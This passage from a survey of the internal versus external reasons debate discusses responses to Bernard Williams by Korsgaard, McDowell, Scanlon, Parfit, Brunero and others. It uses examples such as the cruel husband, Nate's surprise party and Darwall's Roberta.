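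This reading avoids several objections to the usual one. Williams does not have to assume that beliefs cannot motivate, or that reasoning can only find means to existing ends. His question about what Owen would come to believe is central to the argument rather than a digression. His target is also narrower, namely philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Stephen Darwall, who thought that a person could recognize a reason without knowing anything about his own psychology.

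Finlay also improves on Williams's explanation of why sound deliberation includes correct facts but not moral concern. People talk about reasons to influence one another. If we tell a woman who does not care about morality that she would help if only she did care, we put no pressure on her. Telling her what she would do if she made no mistakes does put pressure on her, because anyone who deliberates wants to avoid mistakes. This supplies the connection that Sobel found missing between wanting to be well informed and deliberating soundly, but it works only if claims about reasons are meant for the person whose reasons they are.

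Finlay thinks the first premise is the weakest part of the argument. Even if a reason is a kind of explanation, it could explain why acting would be good in some respect, as Finlay prefers, rather than why someone would act. The fact that the medicine will cure the man explains why it would be good for him to take it, whatever he would do after deliberating. Finlay's reading gives Williams a better argument, but only someone who already thinks that reasons explain what people would do has to accept its conclusion.

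### Korsgaard's objection

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguishes content scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason alone can guide choices, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason alone can move anyone to act. Hume and Williams are usually understood to argue from motivational scepticism to a conclusion about which reasons people have. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism depends on content scepticism. If reason did require something of people, she says, these arguments could not show that rational people would be unable to act on it. Her argument does not establish that reason requires anything.

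Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, sets out Korsgaard's argument in detail before criticizing it. Korsgaard agrees with Williams that reasons must be capable of motivating people, but adds that they need only be capable of motivating *rational* people. People are not always rational, and rage, grief or illness can stop someone from being moved by a consideration she recognizes as a reason.

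Even ordinary reasoning about means can fail to move someone. Korsgaard imagines a being who can work out what would bring about its ends but is not moved by this knowledge. Hume would have to say that such a being did not really want the end, or wanted something else more. Korsgaard thinks it might just be irrational, and that its failure to act would not show that it had no reason to take the means. If so, the fact that the man who needs medicine is indifferent to his health does not show that he has no reason to care about it. To reach that conclusion, Williams would first have to show that reason does not require people to care about their health, which is a claim about what reason requires rather than about what can move people.

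Korsgaard also questions Williams's account of the agent's subjective motivational set (S). If S contained only ends and desires, practical reasoning could do little more than find means. But she suggests that S might also contain a capacity to be moved by reason itself, and that every rational being might have this capacity.

Williams accepted nearly all of this. Finlay quotes him as having "no basic disagreement" with Korsgaard's paper on this point. On his view, if everyone who deliberates has a capacity that would lead them, when they use it properly, to be moved by some consideration, then everyone has an internal reason to act on it. He even counted Kant as someone who believed only in internal reasons. But Williams can still demand an argument that everyone has such a capacity. A later section considers the attempts by Korsgaard and Julia Markovits to provide one.

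Once Williams agrees with Korsgaard, however, his argument no longer shows that the man with the medicine has no reason to take it. It shows only that he has a reason if and only if sound deliberation could bring him to care, assuming Williams is right that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Whether it could depends on how much reasoning can achieve, which the argument leaves open.

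Russell thinks Korsgaard dismisses motivational scepticism too quickly. Korsgaard cites something like grief or rage to explain why reasons fail to move someone, but she thinks no special explanation is needed when they succeed, because being moved by reasons is part of being rational. She compares this with belief, where nobody looks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that believing something does not make anyone's body move.

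Russell illustrates the problem by imagining someone who claims that there are cold flames that can set things alight. When asked how, this person replies that the flames must ignite anything flammable, because anything they failed to ignite would not be flammable. This doesn't explain how a cold flame could start a fire. In Russell's view, Korsgaard's answer has the same fault, since she says that reason moves rational people and then counts anyone it does not move as less than rational. Followers of Hume can at least name desire as the source of the motivation.

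The comparison is fair, but it favors Hume less than it may seem to. Korsgaard describes a being who knows the means to its ends but is not moved to take them, which suggests that a desire and a belief about means are not enough to motivate action either. The being must also be disposed to put the two together, and followers of Hume tend to take this disposition for granted. Russell claims only that the two kinds of scepticism are distinct and that Korsgaard has not answered the motivational kind. He also notes that a sceptic can use Korsgaard's own requirement, that reasons must be able to motivate, against her. If nobody can explain how pure reasoning would motivate us, that is some evidence that it does not give us any reasons.

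### The comparison with reasons for belief

In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero observes that few of the philosophers who claim to understand Williams's argument are convinced by it. He examines and rejects several newer arguments for the same conclusion, two of which rely on comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief.

Comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief seems at first to support the view that there are external reasons. Suppose someone does not want to know how a film ends, and a reliable friend tells her that it ends tragically. She now has a reason to believe that it does, although the belief serves none of her desires and frustrates one of them.

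Alan Goldman (2009) tries to turn the comparison between belief and action in favour of internalism by asking what each aims at. A belief succeeds if it is true, and reasons for belief indicate truth. Goldman says an action succeeds if it satisfies the desires that prompted it, so reasons for action should indicate how to satisfy those desires.

Brunero tests Goldman's standard of success against an incident in which he kicked his garage door in frustration over a household repair. If he wanted to kick the door and did not miss, the kick was a complete success by that standard, just as walking away would have been if he had wanted to do that. But he clearly had more reason to walk away. Goldman answers that satisfying a shallow desire is self-defeating when it thwarts a deeper one, such as the desire to avoid pain.

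Brunero objects that Goldman has now changed the aim of action from satisfying the desire behind it to satisfying one's desires as fully as possible. It is part of the concept of belief that a false belief is mistaken, but the concept of action does not similarly include the idea that an action is mistaken if it fails to satisfy the agent's desires as fully as possible. An externalist could just as justifiably say that actions aim at promoting what is valuable.

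Parfit objected that, for internalists, every chain of reasons must end in a desire that the person has no reason to have. Goldman replies that people do not need reasons for their deepest concerns, and that giving reasons for loving one's own children would be worse than odd. Brunero agrees that a loving parent does not need to hear such reasons, but points out that they may still exist. A considerate husband needs no persuading to be nice to his wife, yet her needs can still be a reason for him to be nice to her.

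Markovits (2014) holds that what a person has reason to believe depends mostly on what they already believe and on the standards of procedural rationality. The exception is sensory experience, which can give someone a reason to believe that they are seeing red whatever else they believe. Markovits finds no such exception for action, because no ends are so uncontroversial that they never require justification. What a person has reason to do should therefore depend entirely on what they already want and on procedural rationality.

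Brunero first questions her account of belief with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without looking properly at the patient's chart, which records a severe allergy. Nothing the doctor already believes suggests that the drug will do harm. Yet it is natural to say the doctor had conclusive reason to believe it would be harmful, since the evidence was available and she negligently missed it.

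In his second case, the doctor is extremely thorough, but the patient has a rare reaction that nobody could have foreseen. It seems odd to say that the doctor had a reason to believe the drug would do harm, apparently because she is not to blame. This is a main motivation for tying reasons for belief to what a person believes or could find out. But it doesn't extend to desires, since a doctor who knowingly prescribes a drug that will harm her patient because she doesn't care is certainly to blame.

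Williams could reply that the third doctor is callous, without claiming that she has a reason to act differently. That would be consistent with what he says about the Wingraves. But this reply would not save Markovits's comparison, because Brunero uses blame only to show that ignorance and indifference are different kinds of excuse.

### Reasoning with someone and reasoning about someone

Manne (2014), in *Internalism about Reasons, Sad but True?*, starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes people can take to one another. They can treat a person as someone to talk to and reason with, or as an object to manage or cure. Manne defines a reason as a consideration that an ideal adviser would be apt to mention when reasoning with the person about what to do. The adviser is fully informed, procedurally rational and well disposed towards her.

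Because the adviser is fully informed, she knows which considerations the person will never accept. According to Manne, if the adviser kept pressing one of them, she would stop reasoning with the person and start trying to manage them. So the adviser will not mention such considerations, and they are not reasons for that person. If recognizing a reason involves some motivation to act on it, people have a reason to do something only if a conversation with such an adviser would leave them motivated to do it. Hyun devised his example of Ms. Introvert as an objection to this view.

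Manne denies that a reason can apply to someone if there would never be any point in offering it to him. Externalists will naturally reply that a claim can be true even when making it is pointless. Williams describes a husband who treats his wife badly and has nothing in his subjective motivational set, S, that could lead him to treat her better. An externalist will say that her needs are a reason for him to change, even though telling him so would be pointless. Brunero acknowledges that this reply begs the question against Manne, so he looks for objections that do not.

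One objection to Manne's view is that it gives the wrong result for beliefs. Propaganda might leave a woman so dogmatic that no conversation could get her to accept the evidence in front of her. By Manne's standard, she would have no reason to believe what the evidence supports. But being brainwashed seems bad largely because it makes a person insensitive to such reasons.

In his other objection, Brunero accepts Manne's idea that we should understand reasons by looking at how people use them, but points out that people also reason *about* others. Two friends might list the pros and cons of Bernie's going to UCLA without considering which of them would impress Bernie. These pros and cons function like reasons, since they can outweigh one another and together support a verdict about what he should do. Brunero compares Manne to someone who watches only a baseball league in which pitchers have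 to bat and concludes that nobody can pitch without batting.

Manne could say that the friends are listing what would be good about Bernie's going, not his reasons for going. She would then have to explain why only the conversation with Bernie shows what reasons are, which seems hard to do without assuming her conclusion. The example also weakens Finlay's defence of Williams, which relied on the idea that people talk about reasons in order to influence the person who has them. Bernie's friends may not intend to tell him anything.

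### The surprise party

The remaining argument is closest to Williams's own. Hille Paakkunainen proposes that a fact is a decisive reason for someone to do something only if, deliberating well, she would do it because of that fact. Internalism follows if deliberating well means roughly what Williams meant by it. John McDowell avoids this result by saying that a good deliberator must also have the motivations of a virtuous person. Brunero uses an example from Mark Schroeder to question Paakkunainen's proposal.

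Nate loves successful surprise parties in his honor but can't stand unsuccessful ones. His friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him with a party, and he suspects nothing. The party is surely a reason for him to go in, but he cannot go in for that reason, because learning about the party would spoil the surprise and remove the reason.

Kieran Setiya's treatment of a related case suggests that the surprise party is a reason for Nate to be glad if he goes in, but not a reason to go in. Brunero answers that Nate ought to go in, in the sense of "ought" that an informed adviser would use. What someone ought to do depends on what he has most reason to do, and a reason to be glad afterward does not contribute to that. Brunero then imagines a second guest of honor, who loves surprises as much as Nate but does not mind having them spoiled. If nobody spoils the surprise, both will enjoy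 their parties equally. It would be strange if only the second guest ought to go in, just because Nate would have stayed away if he had found out.

Paakkunainen replies that if Nate does have a decisive reason to go in, he could act on it only by accident, however wise and well informed he was. She finds that hard to believe. Brunero thinks we already accept similar cases. A man whose drink contains an undetectable poison ought not to drink it, but without some miraculous source of information he will avoid it only by luck. Brunero concedes that a fully informed drinker could reason his way to putting down the glass, while a fully informed Nate would have no surprise to look forward to.

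It may not take an accident to get Nate into the living room. A friend he trusts could tell him that he has a good reason to go in but refuse to say what it is. Williams allows that people sometimes act on authority, believing that they have some reason without knowing which. But Nate would be acting on his friend's word, not because of the party, so he would still not meet Paakkunainen's condition.

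The imagined adviser from the previous section gives the right answer in Nate's case. The adviser starts from Nate's S, knows about the party, and does not need to be surprised, so he will conclude that Nate should go in. But anyone who gives this answer accepts that Nate has a reason that he himself could not act on, and so rejects the first premise of Williams's argument. Brunero therefore concludes that the argument is unsound.

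Sobel also rejects the requirement that reasons be able to explain actions, but he still thinks that people's reasons depend on their motivations. Nate's case fits this view well, since he has a reason to go in only because he loves surprise parties. The man with the medicine has no motivation of that kind, so an externalist needs another argument to show that he has a reason to take it.

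## How defenders of external reasons reply

Defenders of external reasons usually start from someone who plainly seems to have a reason he does not care about. Williams himself described such a person in his 1989 essay, a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells the man that he has a reason to be nicer to her, namely that she is his wife, and he answers that he really does not care. The speaker tries other considerations, but none connects with anything in his S.

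Suppose also that the man has his facts right. He knows that his wife is afraid of him and lies awake after their quarrels. He reasons without mistakes, and treating her better would not get him anything else he wants, such as a quiet house or the good opinion of his neighbours. Williams concludes that he has no reason to treat her better. John McDowell, Scanlon and Parfit all think he has one, though they disagree about why he has it and what is wrong with him.

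### Upbringing and conversion

In his argument against external reasons, Williams assumed that people can come to see a matter rightly only by deliberating correctly. In *Might there be external reasons?*, McDowell (1995) looks for another way they could come to see it rightly. He is concerned with people who, like the husband, are unmoved by ethical reasons.

If the husband changed, McDowell would call it "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly" (quoted in Cadilha 2019, *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*). A better upbringing might have produced this change, but now that he is an adult, it might take something like a conversion. For McDowell, his wife's fear was a reason to stop all along, and the conversion would only enable him to see it. Axel Honneth, whom Cadilha also quotes, compares such a man to someone closed to modern music, who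 can't be argued into enjoying twelve-tone pieces.

McDowell bases this on Aristotle's view that a good upbringing teaches people to notice what matters. In an earlier essay, he describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and calls it a sort of perceptual capacity. A kind person who sees that someone needs comforting knows something, even if he never thinks of comforting her as kind. The husband lacks this knowledge. He has made no mistake in reasoning, so McDowell can say he is wrong about his situation without calling him irrational.

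But it is hard to say what the husband fails to perceive. Cruel people can be very observant, and this man may know exactly which remark will hurt his wife most. According to Cadilha, McDowell's view implies that two people who understand a situation in exactly the same way must see the same reasons in it. McDowell therefore has to say that the husband's understanding is incomplete, because he sees his wife's fear but not that it calls for him to stop. Williams could accept this description and add that seeing her fear that way is just what caring about her involves. McDowell would partly agree, since he thinks we credit a kind person with a desire to help only because we understand him as acting on what he sees. But the comparison with perception then gives Williams little reason to believe that there was anything for the husband to see.

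Another problem is which conversions to trust. A moving speech from the Wingraves might convert Owen to military honour, and afterwards he too would think his eyes had been opened. McDowell replies that nobody can check an ethical outlook from outside all ethical outlooks, and he calls the wish to do so a fantasy. People can criticize parts of their outlook only while relying on the rest. Cadilha worries that such criticism will merely reproduce the tradition a person grew up in. This worry seems too pessimistic, since people brought up to think that husbands may bully their wives have sometimes drawn on other beliefs, about fairness or their own daughters, to reject that idea.

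A more serious complaint, made by Charles Larmore and repeated by Cadilha, is that an account of upbringing explains how people come to respond to reasons, but not what those reasons are if they existed before anyone responded to them. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell against critics who think that moral reasons are incomplete until someone grounds them in pure practical reason. He may well be right, but Larmore can accept that moral reasons need no such grounding and still ask what it means to say that the husband's reason was there all along.

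Smith and Pettit (2006), in *External reasons*, point out that McDowell is committed to saying people can have reasons that they lack the capacity to recognize and respond to, a capacity they could develop only through a conversion. Whether a person has this capacity then looks like a matter of luck. Nate also had a reason he could not act on when his friends were waiting to surprise him, but he lacked only a piece of information and would have enjoyed the party as the person he already was. The husband, by contrast, would have to become a different sort of man before he could be glad to have changed.

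### Williams's answer to McDowell

Williams replied to McDowell in his 1995 "Replies". Finlay reports that Williams agreed he had been wrong to treat "irrational" as the crucial term. But Williams still held that a claim about a person's reasons should "say something special" about that person, and not just apply a general normative judgement to him. McDowell's claim about the husband seems to be of this general kind. It implies that a virtuous person in his place would treat the wife better, which is true of any husband in a similar marriage, whatever he is like.

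Williams also argued that what a virtuous person would do is a poor guide to what anyone else has reason to do. A man who knows he has little self-control has good reason to avoid things that a temperate person could safely do. Similarly, a kind man who had quarrelled with his wife might talk it over with her, but if the husband in the example tried this, he would probably start shouting, and it would be better for his wife if he went for a walk.

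This is the problem of the angry squash player again, and McDowell can solve it in the same way, by treating the virtuous person as an adviser. A virtuous adviser who knew the husband's temper would tell him to go out. That advice is specific to the husband because it takes account of his faults as well as his circumstances, but it does not take account of whether he cares about his wife. If Williams insists that it must, he is restating reasons internalism without giving a further argument for it.

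The adviser model does not remove every difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conditions like McDowell's can be trivial. If being virtuous simply means being moved by all the reasons one has, then everyone would be moved by his reasons if he were virtuous, and we learn nothing from this about which reasons anyone has. McDowell needs another way to understand what virtue is, and he relies on particular judgements that well-brought-up people make, which the husband does not share.

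Williams and McDowell are closer than their labels suggest. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams says that there is no sharp line between reasoning and conversion, and that we have reason to encourage people to develop motives such as a sense of fairness. So he could recommend the same upbringing as McDowell. If the husband's conversion grew out of imaginative reflection on things he already cared about, Williams could say that the husband had an internal reason. They disagree only if nothing in the husband's motivational set, S, would lead him to that change.

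### Missing a reason without being irrational

Scanlon defends external reasons by distinguishing irrationality from mistakes about reasons, without comparing virtue to perception. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that a person is irrational, in the clearest sense, when his attitudes do not conform to his own judgements. Someone who lights a cigarette while still judging that he has compelling reason to give up smoking is irrational in this sense. The husband is not, because he judges that his wife's fear gives him no reason to behave differently, and he behaves accordingly. In Scanlon's view, he is mistaken about his reasons.

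People make mistakes of this kind about beliefs as well. A juror may think carefully about the evidence and still give too little weight to a witness's motive for lying. She has underestimated the strength of a reason, but we need not call her irrational, and doing so would not help us change her mind.

This distinction lets Scanlon answer Williams's charge that people who make external claims are bluffing when they imply that someone is irrational. Scanlon can agree that it would be baseless to call the husband irrational, but deny that he is doing so. When he says the husband is missing a reason, he means that something counts in favour of the husband's treating his wife better and that the husband does not see this. Once Williams had conceded to McDowell that "irrational" was the wrong word, he could no longer call the claim bluff on the original grounds.

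To argue that the claim is true, Scanlon appeals to the generality of judgements about reasons. If I think that my wife's distress gives me a reason to be gentler with her, I seem committed to thinking that anyone in relevantly similar circumstances has the same reason. A decent man usually thinks he has this reason because his wife is upset, not because he happens to care about her. If her distress gives him the reason, then the cruel husband should have one too when his wife is upset.

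Williams can resist this with the help of a distinction from Queloz. A claim about reasons can seem external because it doesn't mention the person's motivations, or because it concerns someone whose motivations provide no basis for an internal reason. The decent man's thought about his wife seems external only in the first way, and it may still be true that he would not have the reason if his motivations were different. Williams can therefore say that the two husbands' circumstances differ in a relevant way, because one of them cares and the other doesn't. Scanlon will reply that this difference is not relevant. Neither can settle the matter by appealing to generality, since they disagree about which similarities count.

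The drawback of Scanlon's position is that it gives us no argument the husband must accept by his own standards. If he were irrational, we could show him that his conduct conflicted with something he accepted. But he accepts nothing that conflicts with it. Scanlon can say only that he is wrong about what matters, and the man can hear this without feeling any pressure to change. This is a serious loss to anyone who hoped that rational argument could force cruel people to be kinder. It is less clear that it counts against the truth of Scanlon's position, since people are often wrong in ways that nobody can prove to them.

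### Future agony

Parfit goes further than McDowell or Scanlon by holding that all reasons are external. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) argues that there are truths about reasons that we cannot reduce to truths of any other kind. He compares normative concepts to those of time and logic. He says we should not expect to explain time in non-temporal terms, or expect our knowledge of normative truths to resemble our knowledge of the world around us. The fact that the husband's conduct terrifies his wife gives him a reason to change it, and Parfit does not think that having this reason consists in any fact about what the husband would want or do.

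Parfit's best-known argument for believing in such truths, from *On What Matters* (2011), concerns a person's attitude to his own future. Suppose the husband is as indifferent to himself as he is to his wife. He knows that an illness will put him in agony next year unless he sees a doctor this week. He imagines the agony fully, makes no mistakes, and finds that he has no desire to prevent it. The agony also would not interfere with anything else he now wants.

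Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument in three steps, which in this case run as follows.

1. The husband has a reason now to avoid his future agony.
2. If his reasons depended on his present desires, or on those he would have after informed deliberation, he would have no such reason.
3. So his reasons do not depend on those desires.

Parfit directs the argument against subjectivism, which he takes to be the view that people's reasons depend on desires of this sort. Sobel thinks the argument has an advantage over arguments from morality. Many subjectivists have been willing to say that only some people have reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that only some have reason to avoid agony.

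Sobel accepts the first step and disputes the second, starting from Parfit's own account of agony. Parfit holds that it is bad to have a sensation one intensely dislikes, not that the sensation is bad just because of its intrinsic quality. He also holds that nobody has reasons for or against disliking it. So the husband will certainly mind the agony when it comes, although he does not mind the prospect now. Parfit's account therefore makes the badness of agony depend on the sufferer's attitude, as a subjectivist would expect.

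Parfit argues that subjectivists cannot take advantage of this, because a dislike is not a desire. People can want something in the future, but they can dislike only the sensations they are having now. Desires can also be fulfilled, while dislikes cannot. He adds that likes and dislikes, unlike desires, can make our conscious states good or bad. Sobel answers that this last point assumes what Parfit needs to prove. The first two points show that disliking a sensation differs from one kind of desire, wanting not to be in a state that one dislikes, but disliking a sensation might still be another kind of desire.

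Sobel suggests that liking one sensation more than another is the same as preferring to have it because of how it feels, or at least that the two always go together. Roger Crisp offered the counterexample of someone who has never felt serious pain and might briefly want to feel it, without enjoying it. Sobel replies that this person wants the pain because it is new, not because of how it feels. He also points out that preferences based on how a sensation feels are unusually well informed, since a person having a sensation knows exactly what it is like. Subjectivists already have grounds for taking well-informed desires more seriously than others.

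This does not answer Parfit's main point, which is that the husband has no such desire or dislike yet. Subjectivists' best reply is to drop the restriction to present desires. They can then say that the husband has a reason to see a doctor now because next year he will want very strongly for the agony to stop. Sobel has suggested a reply of this kind. In the abstract of a talk at the LSE, Eden Lin argues that subjectivists cannot give this reply without accepting something otherwise implausible.

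The reply might imply that people have too many reasons. Suppose a student despises wealth but expects to crave it when she is fifty. If every future desire gave people reasons now, she would already have a reason to start getting rich. A subjectivist could try to avoid this by counting only future desires about how an experience feels while the person is having it. That would cover agony but not the craving for wealth. The restriction has some independent support because these desires are so well informed, though it may look designed to escape Parfit's argument.

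Williams cannot use this reply without changing his view, because his test starts from a person's existing motivations. He could point out that almost anyone who vividly imagined being in agony would come to want to avoid it. But Parfit can stipulate that the husband is an exception, and Williams accepted that a person could be indifferent to his own needs without making any mistake. Williams would then have to say that the husband has no reason to see a doctor. I find this much harder to believe than the corresponding claim about Owen and the army.

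Yet even if future desires count, they give the husband a reason to prevent only his own suffering. His wife will also hate what happens to her next year, but her dislikes are not his. If Parfit's argument instead succeeds as it stands, there is at least one external reason, and any argument that there could be none is unsound. Parfit would still need to explain why the husband has a reason to prevent his wife's suffering as well as his own. He can say that suffering is bad in the same way whoever has it, but the example of future agony does not establish that further claim.

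The blog post *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) recommends a less ambitious argument than Parfit's. Nihilists, who think there are no reasons at all, would have to reject Parfit's first step, so his argument has more opponents than it needs. The post recommends attacking the reasons that subjectivists say people do have. In its example, Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If torturing it would serve his desires, a subjectivist seems committed to saying that this gives him a reason to do it.

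Suppose the husband enjoys frightening his wife. Williams's test states a necessary condition for having a reason, so it leaves open whether he has a reason to frighten her, as it did for the sadist. But if the condition is also sufficient, as Williams thought it probably was, the husband's enjoyment gives him a reason to continue, and nothing gives him a reason to stop. This is a worse result than his lacking a reason to be kind.

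### What Williams would still say to him

Williams was willing to call the husband ungrateful, inconsiderate, hard, sexist, nasty, selfish and brutal, and to say that it would be better if he treated his wife well. He refused only to say that the husband had a reason to do so. In *Internal and external reasons*, he remarks that the trouble with an egoistic person is not characteristically that he is irrational. Few wives would consider irrationality a more serious charge than selfishness or brutality, though a philosopher might.

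He also did not think that such words merely express dislike. Scanlon quotes his view that the world guides how we use terms like "brutality" and "gratitude", so people can apply them rightly or wrongly. If the husband is brutal, he remains so even if he doesn't mind being brutal and doesn't agree that he is.

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argued against Williams that to be inconsiderate is to fail to be moved by considerations that one ought to treat as reasons. If a wife's distress is not a reason for her husband, it is hard to see why his indifference to it is a defect in him.

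Williams's own wording suggests an answer to Scanlon's objection. He says that when a term like "brutality" applies, this "often provides someone with a reason for action", not that it always provides the brutal person with one. The husband's brutality gives his wife a reason to leave him and her brother a reason to help her. We can also find someone defective without thinking that he is ignoring his own reasons, as when we say that a tone-deaf man hears less than other people do. But Scanlon's objection keeps some of its force, because we hold the husband's cruelty against him in a way that we don't hold tone-deafness against anyone.

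This is an instance of a general conflict described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Many people think that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever he wants, and that an act is wrong for someone only if he has a reason not to do it. Together, these claims conflict with a third, that he has such a reason only if it connects with his desires. Defenders of external reasons reject the third claim. Others have become relativists about morality or have concluded that all moral claims are false. Philippa Foot held in 1972 that an act can be wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. Williams's remarks about the husband come closest to this view, with "cruel" in place of "wrong".

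Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, extends the point to whole societies. Suppose that men in some society beat their wives, and that no sound deliberation from where they are now could change their view. According to Williams, if we insist that they have decisive reason to stop, we can mean only that the world would be better if they did. Wilson thinks we can still be confident that it would be better, and need not suppress our feelings of blame.

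### Blame that creates its own reason

Blame is still awkward for Williams. When people blame the husband to his face, they treat him as someone who ignored a reason to behave better. If he had no such reason, they seem to be blaming him for nothing.

In his 1989 essay, Williams answers that blame can be proleptic, meaning that it treats something as already true in a way that may help make it true. Most people want the respect of at least some others. When someone whom a man respects blames him for how he treats his wife, he learns what that person expects of him, and his wish for respect may lead him to start caring about it, which gives him a reason he did not have before. Queloz notes that Miranda Fricker has since developed this idea. *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame* (Tsai 2017) examines how the wish for another person's respect makes blame effective.

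The proposal faces a dilemma. If the husband already wanted the respect of people who hate cruelty, he could perhaps have reasoned from this desire to treating his wife better, so he had an ordinary internal reason before anyone blamed him. If he did not want anyone's respect, he had no desire through which blame could move him. Blame does not seem to create a reason in either case.

Bagley, in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, argues that these cannot be the only possibilities if it is ever appropriate to address blame to someone. He draws on Williams's distinction between what a person could conclude by sound deliberation and what he would conclude. A man's existing attitudes may allow him to reason soundly to any of several conclusions, depending on how he weighs the same considerations. There may then be no fact about which conclusion he would reach, and blame can help to settle how much weight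 he gives to his wife's feelings.

Bagley's main example, according to De Mesel's reply to him, comes from E. M. Forster's *Howards End*. Margaret Schlegel has forgiven her husband Henry for having had a mistress. When her sister takes a lover, Henry drives her from the house. Margaret calls him stupid, hypocritical and cruel, and demands that he see the connection between the two cases. Henry has accepted forgiveness for much the same thing, so he has something to reason from. But he might also persuade himself that the cases are different, and it may not be settled in advance which conclusion he will reach.

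Williams's husband is unlike Henry, because nothing in his attitudes leaves the question open. Williams accepts the consequence, and says that we are likely to regard people whom blame cannot reach in this way as hopeless or dangerous rather than as fit to be blamed. This is roughly the change that Strawson described, from reasoning with someone to managing him. Williams's view has the uncomfortable result that a man can escape blame by being bad enough. Externalists avoid this result because they can say that the husband had a reason and ignored it. But they must then explain why it is fair to blame someone for ignoring a reason he could not recognize, which is a difficulty for McDowell in particular.

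Wilson tries to keep both the blame and most of Williams's view. She treats giving reasons as something one person does to another, and holds that the reason must belong to somebody's motivational set, but not necessarily the hearer's. When a neighbour tells the husband that he has a reason to stop, the reason comes from the neighbour's concerns. She adds that moral reasons exist to protect people from one another, so it is unsurprising if they often feel like impositions. This describes such conversations well, but the husband can reply that the neighbour has only told him what the neighbour cares about, and Scanlon and Parfit meant to tell him something else.

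### How much of the dispute is verbal

The parties all accept that the husband has made no factual error, that he cannot reason from what he cares about to treating his wife well, that he is cruel, and that other people have reason to stop him. Williams, McDowell and Scanlon also agree that he need not be irrational. They disagree over whether to say that he has a reason to change. Scanlon came to think that his remaining disagreement with Williams mattered little. Skorupski observes that critics have struggled to say how internal and external reasons differ, and have found it even harder to say how the difference bears on modern morality.

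Williams and Parfit may be using the word "reason" differently. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, quotes Williams's comparison of the internalist to an imaginative, informed adviser who takes seriously the words "If I were you". This adviser tries to work out what the husband could come to see as worth doing, given what he is like. Parfit asks what counts in favour of the husband's treating his wife better. Her suffering could count in favour of his stopping even if the adviser has nothing to offer him.

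According to Sobel, Parfit sometimes suggests that theories like Williams's are disguised tautologies. If "he has a reason" just means that sound deliberation would move him, then saying that the husband has no reason only repeats that sound deliberation would not move him, which everyone has already granted. Sobel prefers to treat subjectivism as a substantive account of what gives people reasons. Scanlon also read Williams as making a substantive claim about which reasons people have. Queloz thinks this is a misreading, and that Williams was explaining what makes claims about reasons true, not telling people which considerations to take into account.

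The choice between these readings matters more than the word, because it determines whether Williams and Parfit disagree. If Williams meant that nothing counts in favour of the husband's stopping unless the husband could be brought to care, he contradicts Parfit, and the example is strong evidence against him, since the wife's terror seems to count in favour of stopping whatever her husband cares about. If Williams meant only that sound deliberation could not bring the husband to care, he was right about the husband but did not contradict Parfit.

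Neither reading removes one disagreement. Williams thought that external claims, once clearly separated from internal ones, are "false, or incoherent, or really something else misleadingly expressed". Parfit thought they were often true, and that nothing could be more important than whether they were. So they disagree about whether anything can count in favour of an action independently of what people care about or could come to care about. They could agree to use different words for internal and external reasons and still disagree about whether Parfit's word applied to anything.

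Phan proposes that philosophers stop arguing about whether reasons must be able to motivate and ask instead which facts give people reasons. That would improve the argument about the husband by directing attention to his wife's suffering rather than the meaning of "reason". It would not help explain how anyone like him might come to care. The example stipulates that he could not come to care by reasoning. Actual people want many things at once, and how often the stipulation holds for them depends on how far they can reason from the ends they have to ends they lack.

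## Reasoning from old ends to new ones

Philosophers who follow Hume usually hold that people can reason only from something they already want. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) gives a strict version of this idea, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!". On this principle, reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire was among its premises. His theory of motivation combines the principle with the claim that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and nothing more. Several of Hume's critics agree that whoever acts has some desire, but they think reasoning can create that desire where there was none before. Sinhababu objects that this would make reason the master of the passions, when Hume had called it their slave.

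He thinks the principle is true of human beings, as a matter of psychology, but that other kinds of mind might work differently. So he has to defend it like any other generalization about people, by showing that it can explain apparent exceptions.

### Roberta and the textile workers

Stephen Darwall described one such case in 1983. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and knows only vaguely that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from lung disease and low wages and whose employers use violence to stop them from unionizing. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards someone suggests a boycott, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. According to Darwall, we don't need to suppose that Roberta already wanted to relieve suffering. Her vivid awareness of the workers'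 situation moved her.

Sinhababu thinks Roberta's dismay at the film is evidence of a desire she had before seeing it. People feel displeasure when they vividly picture something they are averse to, or learn that it is more common than they thought. Someone with Roberta's sheltered upbringing who had always wanted other people not to suffer would react just as she does.

Darwall had anticipated this kind of reply and raised two difficulties for it. First, Roberta does not treat the workers' misfortune as an opportunity, the way a hungry person treats a pizza. Sinhababu answers that Roberta wants people not to suffer, which is different from wanting to help them herself, and she would be just as content if somebody else did. Second, people tend to think about what they want, and Roberta had hardly thought about suffering before. Sinhababu replies that he strongly wants his mother not to come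 to harm, yet most days he doesn't think about it, because he knows that she is healthy and lives in a safe place.

He also imagines a viewer called Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated. Pinkerton takes in the film as vividly as Roberta does and then looks for a summer job helping management break the union. So some difference between the two viewers must explain why the film moves Roberta to help and Pinkerton to do harm. That difference need not be a desire, since Darwall could say that Roberta has a sensitivity to reasons that Pinkerton lacks.

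Sinhababu answers that his explanation is simpler. Everyone has to appeal to desires to explain what people do when they are hungry, thirsty or lustful. If desires can also explain Roberta's case, there is no need to add a process by which reasoning creates motivation on its own. The argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing with evidence of Roberta's desire besides her reaction to the film. It would support Sinhababu if she used to cry over injured animals as a child, and Darwall if she had often seen suffering up close and felt nothing.

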